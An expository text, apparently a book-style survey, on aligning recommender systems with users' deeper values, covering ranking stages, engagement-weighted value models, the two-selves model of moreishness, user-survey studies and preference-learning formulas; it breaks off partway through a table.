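# Value Alignment and Preference Learning for Recommender Systems That Serve Users' Deeper Values

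## How recommenders work and what aligning one means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social feed, videos on a home page, songs in a playlist or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. This is much of why it is useful, since people cannot search for a news event they have not heard of. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, trace modern recommenders to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which found patterns across users ("people who liked this also liked that"). Billions of people now use products that depend on recommenders.

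Most recommender systems learn what people want from what people do. They treat a click, a long pause over a video or a shared link as evidence of interest, and recommend similar items. Value alignment is the study of how to make an AI system act on what people value when nobody can write those values down in full. For recommenders, the question is whether software that learns from a person's behaviour can serve what that person cares about, even when the behaviour doesn't reflect it.

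### The four stages

Platforms have mostly kept their ranking code private. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found the same four stages on nearly every platform.

The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or the law, or flag them to be ranked lower later. Unlike the later stages, moderation is generally not personalized.

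Candidate generation then cuts the pool, which can run to billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user. This step has to use little computation. On a service where people follow accounts, the candidates may be recent posts from those accounts. On other services, a small model, sometimes trained to imitate the large ranking model, makes a rough first selection. The large ranking model never scores the items removed at this stage, however much the user would have valued them.

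The ranking stage scores each remaining item and sorts the items by score. Because it scores every item separately, the top ten might all concern one political scandal, so re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. Instagram, for example, has penalised successive posts from the same author. A platform may make such adjustments for reasons other than the user's good. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) points out that a repetitive feed can hold attention today but weaken engagement over the long run.

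One large working example is the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter. X added the feed's actual weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through that code, each request gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scoring narrows these to 50, and 35 reach the screen. When several candidate posts are by the same author, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%.

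### The value model

The formula that produces the ranking score is the value model. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁·Pr(like) + w₂·Pr(comment) + w₃·Pr(share) + w₄·(expected dwell time) − penalties

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item if she sees it, and dwell time is how long she spends looking at it. The penalties are also weighted probabilities, but they concern the item and its source, for example the probability that the item is clickbait or comes from a fake account.

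A made-up example shows how the weights affect a ranking. Ruth watches outrage clips, short videos of strangers behaving badly, and wishes she didn't. She is also learning the guitar. An outrage clip and a short guitar lesson have reached the ranking stage. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) takes the illustrative weights below from Thorburn and colleagues. The predictions are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

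| Term | Weight | Clip: prediction | Clip: points | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
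| **Score** | | | **2.24** | | **2.02** |

The clip ranks first. Now suppose an engineer decides that comments are often quarrels and lowers their weight from 3 to 1. The clip's score falls by 0.40 to 1.84, and the lesson's falls by 0.10 to 1.92. The lesson then ranks first, as it would for any comment weight below about 1.53, even though none of the predictions about Ruth have changed.

A ranker has two different parts, predictions and weights. The predictions come from machine learning models that engineers train on past behaviour and judge by accuracy. The weights are a judgement about what each kind of behaviour is worth. Better prediction would not have helped Ruth, because the model correctly predicted that she would comment on outrage clips.

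Some platforms choose the weights by hand, some vary them from user to user, and some use an algorithm to find the weights that most improve a single overall measure such as retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. The weights also need revision when the product changes. Thorburn and colleagues observe that if a designer makes the like button bigger, people press it more readily, so a like becomes weaker evidence of value.

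In the August release of X's code, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight is multiplied by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has received, so readers who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report wipes out 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

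These weights change over time. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on each release, the weight on a predicted "not interested" tap went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts in a weighted sum, and the same commentary now lists the weight on a like as 0.708. If both readings of the code are right, the tap's penalty fell relative to a like, from about 86 likes in August to about 79 now.

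"Optimising for engagement" usually means ranking items by predicted user behaviour. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. By this definition, engagement is a proxy for value, which is one reason platforms add other signals to the ranking formula.

### Aligned with whom?

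In AI research, the value alignment problem is how to ensure that a system's behaviour fits the values of its principal, the person or group it acts for. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) defines a broader problem for recommenders, the recommender alignment problem, which is to align recommendations with the goals of users, the system's designers, and society as a whole.

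Clickbait was an early and fairly uncontroversial failure. Recommenders that ranked items by the chance of a click rewarded headlines that promised more than the page delivered. Engineers responded by adding dwell time, which is harder to fake, and later by training classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. The 2021 paper calls this practice of building a classifier for a named quality and using it to adjust the ranking "values engineering". According to the paper, the practice worked, but only on one problem at a time, and fixing one problem can create another. For example, switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Designers also tend to address the problems that trouble them and their social circles, because those are the ones they notice.

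The 2022 synthesis uses a definition of values from design research, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Values conflict both between people and within one person. Musicians want exposure, while a streaming service needs to keep its subscribers. Driving directions can satisfy every driver but fill a quiet street with traffic, which harms residents who have never used the app. The synthesis also raises a harder case. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos harm people with eating disorders. Should the platform refuse to show her the dieting videos she asks for?

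The following chapters concentrate on the user's own values. Operators and society matter too, and a feed that suited Ruth perfectly could still harm others, but the problem is unsolved even for one person. Recommenders are usually justified on the grounds that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this justification lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. Methods for settling conflicts between people have the same gap, because they need some account of what each person wants before they can weigh one person's wants against another's. Stray and colleagues describe a food donation service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff jointly designed its matching rule. The designers built a model of each participant's preferences and then had the models vote, so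 even a fair vote would not have corrected errors in the individual models.

### Four things "what Ruth wants" can mean

A system infers Ruth's revealed preferences from her behaviour. She watches outrage clips to the end and argues in the comments, so by this standard she wants them. The concept comes from economics. *Compass* (2026), a study of feeds that adjust to users' reflections, describes social media algorithms as learning from revealed preferences.

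Her stated preference is what she reports when asked. If she taps "show me less of this" on a prompt under a clip, she is stating a preference that contradicts her revealed one.

A reflective preference is one a user holds after considering her goals and how she wants to spend her attention. Researchers often use stated preferences in place of reflective ones. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), for example, treats them as proxies for what users would choose after careful thought. But a user might tap "show me less" because she is in a bad mood, or say in a survey that she prefers documentaries because that is the respectable answer. Stray and colleagues suggest showing the user a summary of what she saw and did over the past month, giving her time to think about it, and then asking how well it matches her goals. Her answer is better evidence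 of a reflective preference than a tap, but it can still be mistaken.

Ruth's wish that she did not *like* outrage clips is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, from second-order desires like Ruth's, which are about which of those wants to have or act on. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every morning, but she does not endorse that want and would rather have become a painter.

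The reflective preference and the meta-preference call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. If Ruth has concluded that she should see fewer clips, a filter is enough. But the filter may leave her appetite for clips unchanged, so that she looks for them elsewhere, and then her meta-preference, to want them less, is still unsatisfied. To satisfy it, Ruth herself has to change, and whether a recommender should have any part in that is a much more delicate question than whether it should hide a video.

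A user's deeper values are, loosely, the goals and standards by which she judges her own momentary wants. She may want to think well of strangers, for example, or to be able to play three songs by the summer. Logs don't record these values directly, but her considered judgements and her wishes about herself are the best evidence a system could hope to get.

Ruth is invented, but similar gaps appear in real feeds. Researchers surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 basic values for a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). They then compared each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the person chose, with the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them.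 The researchers attribute this to people reacting more to what angers them and the algorithm treating those reactions as interest.

The finding concerns stated values and doesn't establish a meta-preference, since some users may be content to read and reply to people they disagree with. The feed may also have changed since the study. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has said that X cut recommendations of such "outrage bait" by an order of magnitude after the results came out, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

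### How the idea took shape

The case for looking beyond users' behaviour is about a decade old in this field. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) criticised recommender research for relying on behaviour both to build systems and to evaluate them, and for ignoring what users said whenever it conflicted with what they did. It gave the example of a 2014 keynote in which Neil Hunt of Netflix acknowledged that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not distinguish users who were getting value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

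Their most useful contribution is to distinguish two reasons a user might say one thing and do another. She may misunderstand her own desires, in which case a system does well to ignore her words and follow her behaviour. Or she may want to change her behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it entrench the habits she wants to escape. Ruth's viewing history could look identical in both cases. More viewing data would improve predictions of what she will watch next, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right, so at some point somebody has to ask her.

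Ekstrand and Willemsen accepted a practitioner's verdict that behavioural data beats explicit ratings "almost always", but they were interested in the exceptions, such as a feed full of "hate-reads" or a user who wants to eat better or change their taste in music or film. For these cases they imagined recommenders that would support users' "better selves". An existing system had already taken a step in this direction by ranking energy-saving measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggesting those a person could manage. The paper proposed a research programme and did not test whether people helped in this way end up more satisfied.

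In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues connected this concern with AI alignment. The earlier argument had been for listening to users. They described a more general problem, in which a system acts for people on an imperfect specification of what those people value, and pointed to techniques from elsewhere in AI for learning values through interaction. They also called for better measures of alignment, user participation in design, and more weight on informed and retrospective judgement, noting that many people watch more television than they later endorse.

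The interdisciplinary synthesis followed a year later. Its 21 authors, including Ekstrand, came from universities, civil society groups and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. They listed values relevant to recommenders, from privacy and entertainment to self-actualisation, drawing partly on a workshop of about 40 people. The journal version, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), reports that almost all the participants were based in the United States. Of the 29 who gave their affiliation, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from academic institutions. The authors added sources from other traditions to compensate. They said they were not offering a general theory of recommender alignment, and they left open several problems, including how to design controls that people will actually use, how to get feedback that does not come from behaviour, and how to optimise for outcomes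 months or years away.

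## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can still fail them, because it learns what they want by watching what they do. People may therefore regret the time they spend on a platform even without the obvious cause, a business model in which advertisers pay for attention and the company takes more of it than users would like to give.

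They start with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in the bowl in front of him. The host wonders whether to refill it. He may love chips, or he may be hoping she will move the bowl out of reach, even as he takes another handful. The nearly empty bowl looks the same in both cases, and if she refills it when he wanted it moved, she makes his evening worse.

### Two selves and one session

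In the model, a user sees items, such as posts or short videos, one after another. Two decision-makers share control of her behaviour. System 2 looks ahead and cares about how the whole session turns out. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, which is a disputable philosophical assumption.

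Four numbers describe the session:

- v, the value of an item: what an average item is worth to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W, the outside option: what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere. Every item costs her W.
- q, the span: the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants more. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.
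- p, the moreishness: the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user takes the next item automatically, without considering whether to leave.

When an item doesn't appeal to a user's system 1, her system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account that system 1 may keep her there too long.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. It has a 1 − q chance of losing interest after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. System 1 does not affect this phase, because system 2 would choose to continue anyway.

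The second phase begins when system 2 has had enough. If the last item didn't appeal to system 1, the user leaves at once. Otherwise she takes another item, and keeps going for as long as system 1 stays hooked. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. These chances add up to p/(1 − p), which is the average number of extra items. Each of them costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together:

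expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Increasing either moreishness or span lengthens the session. Greater moreishness lowers the user's utility, whereas greater span raises it, provided that an item is worth more than the alternative. The platform observes only the session's length, so it can't tell whether a longer session reflects higher or lower utility.

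Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. An item is then worth 1.5 times as much as the alternative, and system 2 wants five items on average.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.33 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.714 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | −1.5 |

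Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 lengthens the session from 5.25 items to 9, while net utility falls from 2.25 to −1.5. A user with foresight would expect the loss in the last row and stay away, so her session length would be zero. The nine-item session applies to a user who hasn't noticed how moreish the feed has become. Foresight would help even a user who entered the stream without choosing to, for example through a clip embedded in another site. She would leave the first time system 1 stopped driving her to continue, after five items on average.

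The user quits when the utility she loses on the unwanted items equals what she gains from the wanted ones, which here happens at p = 5/7, or about 0.714. If a platform kept making its content more moreish, her sessions would lengthen steadily from 5 items to 7.5, and then she would stop using it altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They also prove that, in general, if a platform can change only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero, no better off than if the app did not exist.

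The warning is easier to miss when there are many users, because people differ in what else they could be doing. At p = 0.2, anyone whose outside option is worth less than about 1.43 per item still comes. At p = 0.8, the cut-off falls to about 0.83. Those who remain have the least attractive alternatives. They stay for nine items on average, so an analyst who looked only at visitors' average session length would report a success.

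A platform also cannot solve the problem by measuring session length more precisely. The user at her quitting point watches 7.5 items and gains nothing. A user with the same p of 0.2 and a higher q of about 0.86 also watches 7.5 items on average, but her net utility is about 3.4.

### Chips, salad and the content manifold

A platform can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses features of its content, such as topic, length and style, and each choice produces a combination of the three numbers that the platform can't see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the content manifold (a manifold is a curve, a surface or the equivalent in more dimensions). When engineers test two versions of a feed and keep the one with longer sessions, they are moving between points on this manifold while measuring only engagement.

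For some kinds of content, engagement is a good guide to what users want. If nothing is moreish and the available changes to the content raise both value and span, as with salad, longer sessions mean happier users and the platform can safely optimise for engagement. If the available changes raise only moreishness, as with chips, every gain in engagement is a loss to the user.

Most content is probably somewhere in between, since a funnier video may be both harder to leave and more worth watching. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p, with W and q as before. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and raises net utility from 2.5 to 3.5. Above 0.5, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, until at p ≈ 0.86 the user watches almost 11 items for no net gain. Under this assumption, eliminating moreishness would also be a mistake. Minimising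 regret is no safer as a goal, because it can be achieved by having users never visit.

Engagement can mislead even when nobody is impulsive. Suppose Ruth, the guitar learner from the previous chapter, can watch a concise series of lessons with v = 3 and q = 0.5. With p at zero, she watches two lessons on average and gains 4. With a padded series, where v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, she watches five on average and gains 2.5. The padded series scores higher on session length, although she chose every lesson deliberately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

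They also give a condition under which engagement is nearly good enough. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above α, and that the value of all content lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then a user loses at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

when the platform maximises engagement instead of utility. Both terms shrink to nothing as α and β approach zero. The condition concerns the available content, so whether a company should trust its engagement figures depends on what it has to show people as well as on its motives.

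A mixed feed's parameters are the averages of its sources' parameters. Take two sources with the values in the table above, identical except that the first has p = 0.2 and the second has p = 0.8. A feed made entirely of the second source would drive the user away, so the mixture with the longest sessions is six parts of the second to one part of the first, which is just enough of the first to keep her coming back. At that ratio, she is indifferent to visiting. A suggested break works like an item with low moreishness and low value, so it helps the user of a moreish feed a lot and other users little. Autoplay has the opposite effect.

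Giving users a choice does not automatically fix this. On a page that offers several videos, each additional thumbnail gives system 2 a better selection but also adds another chance to tempt system 1. In the paper's calculations, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though it is lower in one constructed case.

A platform needs other evidence to find out what kind of manifold it is on. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session how happy they are with the time they spent. As sessions get longer, utility must eventually fall if p is greater than q, because the extra items are mostly unwanted, and must eventually rise if q is greater than p. They also suggest counting how many people visit and watching whether users tend to leave at a break.

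The model is deliberately simple. Its items are independent of one another, its users never change, and nobody has measured p, q or v on a real platform. Later researchers have still built on it to study users who try to steer what a recommender learns. The model shows that good intentions and perfect behavioural data are not always enough, but how often real feeds resemble chips is an empirical question.

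### Where engagement does track value

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, places the one-tap question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under some videos. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared the answers with behaviour. Viewers' engagement with a video was significantly above their own average when they tapped "satisfied" and significantly below it when they tapped "dissatisfied".

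This agreement is real, but it concerns a narrow matter. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. It appears only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so anyone who swipes away sooner never sees it. The company also deliberately made the question about the current video, to capture immediate experience and not underlying values, so Ruth could be satisfied with each of thirty outrage clips and still regret the half hour she spent watching them.

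*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook's short-video feed how well a video matched their interests. The company's existing rules of thumb for spotting an interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers did not consider more than half of the videos they picked out to be good matches. Engineers then trained a small model on the survey answers, and its precision was 63.2%. In a test on more than ten million users, adding this model to the ranking raised the share of high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

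So ratings and engagement can rise together. The small model also takes the main ranker's predictions of behaviour as inputs and relies heavily on them. Behaviour evidently carries a lot of information about what interests people, but the old rules made poor use of it. The next chapter covers better ways to interpret it.

The broadest evidence comes from a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what they agreed on and the public evidence for it. Ranking by predicted engagement makes people use a platform more, and the effect lasts for months or years. When researchers gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years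 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Time spent is an ambiguous measure, since it can fall simply because a feed becomes less moreish, or easier to stop using. Retention is better evidence, and engagement ranking raises retention too. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, the deliberative system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a returning user is one who expects to benefit. But real users also form habits, and someone who opens an app forty times a day is unlikely to be making a considered decision each time. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may play a major role in overuse and that their model leaves it out.

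Two experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe show that the effect of a change on engagement can reverse over time. Facebook removed some of the penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but by three months watch time had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and a test of that length would have been misleading in both cases. The model assumes that users know from the start how moreish a feed is, but these experiments suggest that real users take months to find out.

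### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

The gap between users' behaviour and what they want is clearest for political content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking, in which 806 users in the United States completed 1,730 surveys. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, reporting the emotions in each tweet, their own reactions to it, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

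Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but this may be because people follow angry accounts. The researchers compared ranked and chronological selections of posts for the same person to see what the ranking added to the user's own choice of whom to follow. They registered their main analysis in advance. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the chronological results varied between users.

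| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Tweets hostile to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

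The last two rows bear most directly on what users want. Over all tweets, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking, with the average answer rising from about 0.51 to 0.53 on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that the engagement ranking kept people on the site for longer, so users' behaviour showed a much clearer preference for it than their answers did.

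In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the twenty or so tweets that each person had judged and kept the ten with the highest answers to the "tweets like this" question, breaking ties at random. Nobody used this feed. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

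Asking readers what they wanted made their feeds less hostile, but partly by shielding them from criticism. Nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides also did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

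An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it, as one would expect if favouring one's own group were a reflex. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, which is awkward for anyone who equates stated preferences with a wiser self. They suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, and that people can want it on reflection too.

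The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing readers' exposure to their own side. The small pool of tweets may also have contributed to the original problem. The engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

The whole audit has other limits. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey) and more likely to be Democrats. It covered only two weeks, under a ranking system that the company has since changed. The ranking had also influenced which accounts people followed over the years, so it affected the chronological list too.

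### A minute of scrolling and ten coins

The audit compared two sets of tweets, whereas *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a small study of Americans aged 18 to 24, documented people engaging with one thing and then saying they wanted another. Three researchers at the University of Maryland gave each participant one minute with a mock feed of eight Facebook posts, some from reliable sources and some from unreliable ones. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

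Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable sources, but in the mock feed they engaged with reliable and unreliable sources about equally. One participant described the same problem on a real platform, where liking a single conspiracy post had brought many more that they didn't want.

In follow-up interviews, twenty participants each chose one of three fictional young people and built a news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by their Facebook engagement. The hand-built feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone", and most preferred their own feed to it.

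The study shows what the gap looks like and how people explain it, but not how common it is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. The design also helped to produce the gap. Participants had a minute to scroll and were told to act instinctively, which is a fair imitation of how people use feeds, but they had time to think during the coin task.

The result on political balance differs from that of the Twitter audit. The hand-built feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement ranking did, and many participants deliberately put opposing sources together. This may be because people choose more balanced feeds for others than for themselves. The Twitter users were saying what they wanted to see themselves, while the young adults were deciding what would be good for somebody else.

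Four of the twenty built feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but did not know which news outlets were reliable, and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. They sincerely valued trustworthy, educational content but could not recognise it, so more self-control would not have helped them.

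### Which behaviour to believe

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect that behaviour will mislead systems towards users' impulses. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn people's reactions better than their judgements. This is an argument, not a new finding, but it matters for the weighted sums that rank most feeds. When a model predicts something poorly, its predictions stay close to the average for every item and hardly affect the order. The well-predicted reactions would then decide the ranking, even if the designer had given considered judgements an equal weight.

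One response is to look for less impulsive behaviour. Participants in the platform workshop thought that active engagement better predicted whether people would keep coming back. They rated a long comment above a short one, and a repost with added text above a bare repost. They also gave more weight to bookmarking an item or following its author, because both show some intention to return.

But people can put a lot of effort into responding to content they don't endorse, as Ruth does when she argues under outrage clips. Workshop participants reported that the conflict between engagement and quality was strongest for political and health content, and that sharing was an especially poor sign of quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed.

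## Inferring what users value from clicks, ratings, surveys and words

Counting bookmarks instead of shares may improve a feed, but the system still has to estimate how much a bookmark shows about what a user values. Preference learning treats this as inference from noisy evidence, such as clicks, ratings, survey answers and written sentences. To interpret that evidence, a system needs a model of how a person with given values would click, rate, answer or write.

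The standard model describes a choice between two items, a and b:

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_a − u_b)))

Here u_a and u_b are what the items are worth to the person, and β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the better one. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If one item is worth 1 more than the other, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Her mistakes are random, and they become rarer as the difference in worth between the items grows.

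Rearranging the formula gives

log-odds of choosing a = ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(u_a − u_b)

so a system that knows how often she chooses a can calculate β(u_a − u_b). It can't separate the two factors. Someone who picks a 80% of the time has log-odds of about 1.39, which fits a difference of 1.39 with β = 1 or a difference of 0.69 with β = 2. Adding the same amount to both values also changes nothing. These ambiguities don't affect the order of the items, so a ranker can live with them.

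The model comes from economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice to the methods that now train language models. The survey cautions that comparisons reveal only differences in value, and only among the kinds of items people have compared. The model also treats values as fixed, but a recommender may change users' values while learning them, as a later chapter discusses.

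### From choices to reward functions

Three families of methods build on this model. Inverse reinforcement learning applies it to sequences of actions. It searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that would explain the observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, searching for behaviour that earns a high total under a given reward function. The earliest inverse methods, from around 2000, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperformed the alternatives. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which largely replaced them, extends the noisy-choice model to whole sequences by assuming that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total value.

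Sequences matter because an action's value may lie in what it leads to. Ruth, the guitar learner from the earlier chapters, may sit through a dull exercise because it will let her play a song next week. Learning a reward function can also be more useful than copying the behaviour. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) first trained a language model to imitate 4,000 expert answers, and a judge preferred it to the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. They also trained a classifier to tell expert answers from a language model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness and length. Further training with the classifier's score as the reward raised the preference rate to 85.8%.

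Reward modelling from comparisons uses the formula more directly. People pick one of two outputs, and a model learns to score each output so that the formula makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. Companies use this method to train chatbots as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A platform could apply it to pairs of posts.

The third approach, the assistance game, treats the person and the machine as acting together, rather than assuming that the machine only watches the person go about her business. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. This gives the machine a reason to ask when it is unsure and the person a reason to teach it, even by doing something she would not otherwise do, such as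 opening a guitar lesson she has already seen so that the feed will offer more.

Inverse reward design, a related technique that Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, treats the metric a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the goal itself. In their 2021 paper on recommender alignment, Stray and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, suggested using it to find combinations of recommender metrics that fit the designer's intent in new situations.

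All three approaches get harder when people don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they are about as good as the best she could have made. In general, her behaviour then reveals her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the others. If she is Boltzmann-rational, an observer can estimate her whole reward function, more accurately for situations she visits often. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly what every option is worth to her, which someone still learning what she likes is unlikely to know.

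### The same choices from different values

Suppose that whenever Ruth can choose between an outrage clip and a guitar lesson, she picks the clip 80% of the time. Set β to 1 and add a term for temptation, a pull towards the clip that has nothing to do with its value to her:

log-odds of choosing the clip = (u_clip − u_lesson) + temptation

The left side is 1.39. Any value difference and temptation that add up to 1.39 fit her behaviour equally well.

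| Temptation | u_clip − u_lesson | Chance she picks the clip | Chance she says the lesson is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 80% | 65% |

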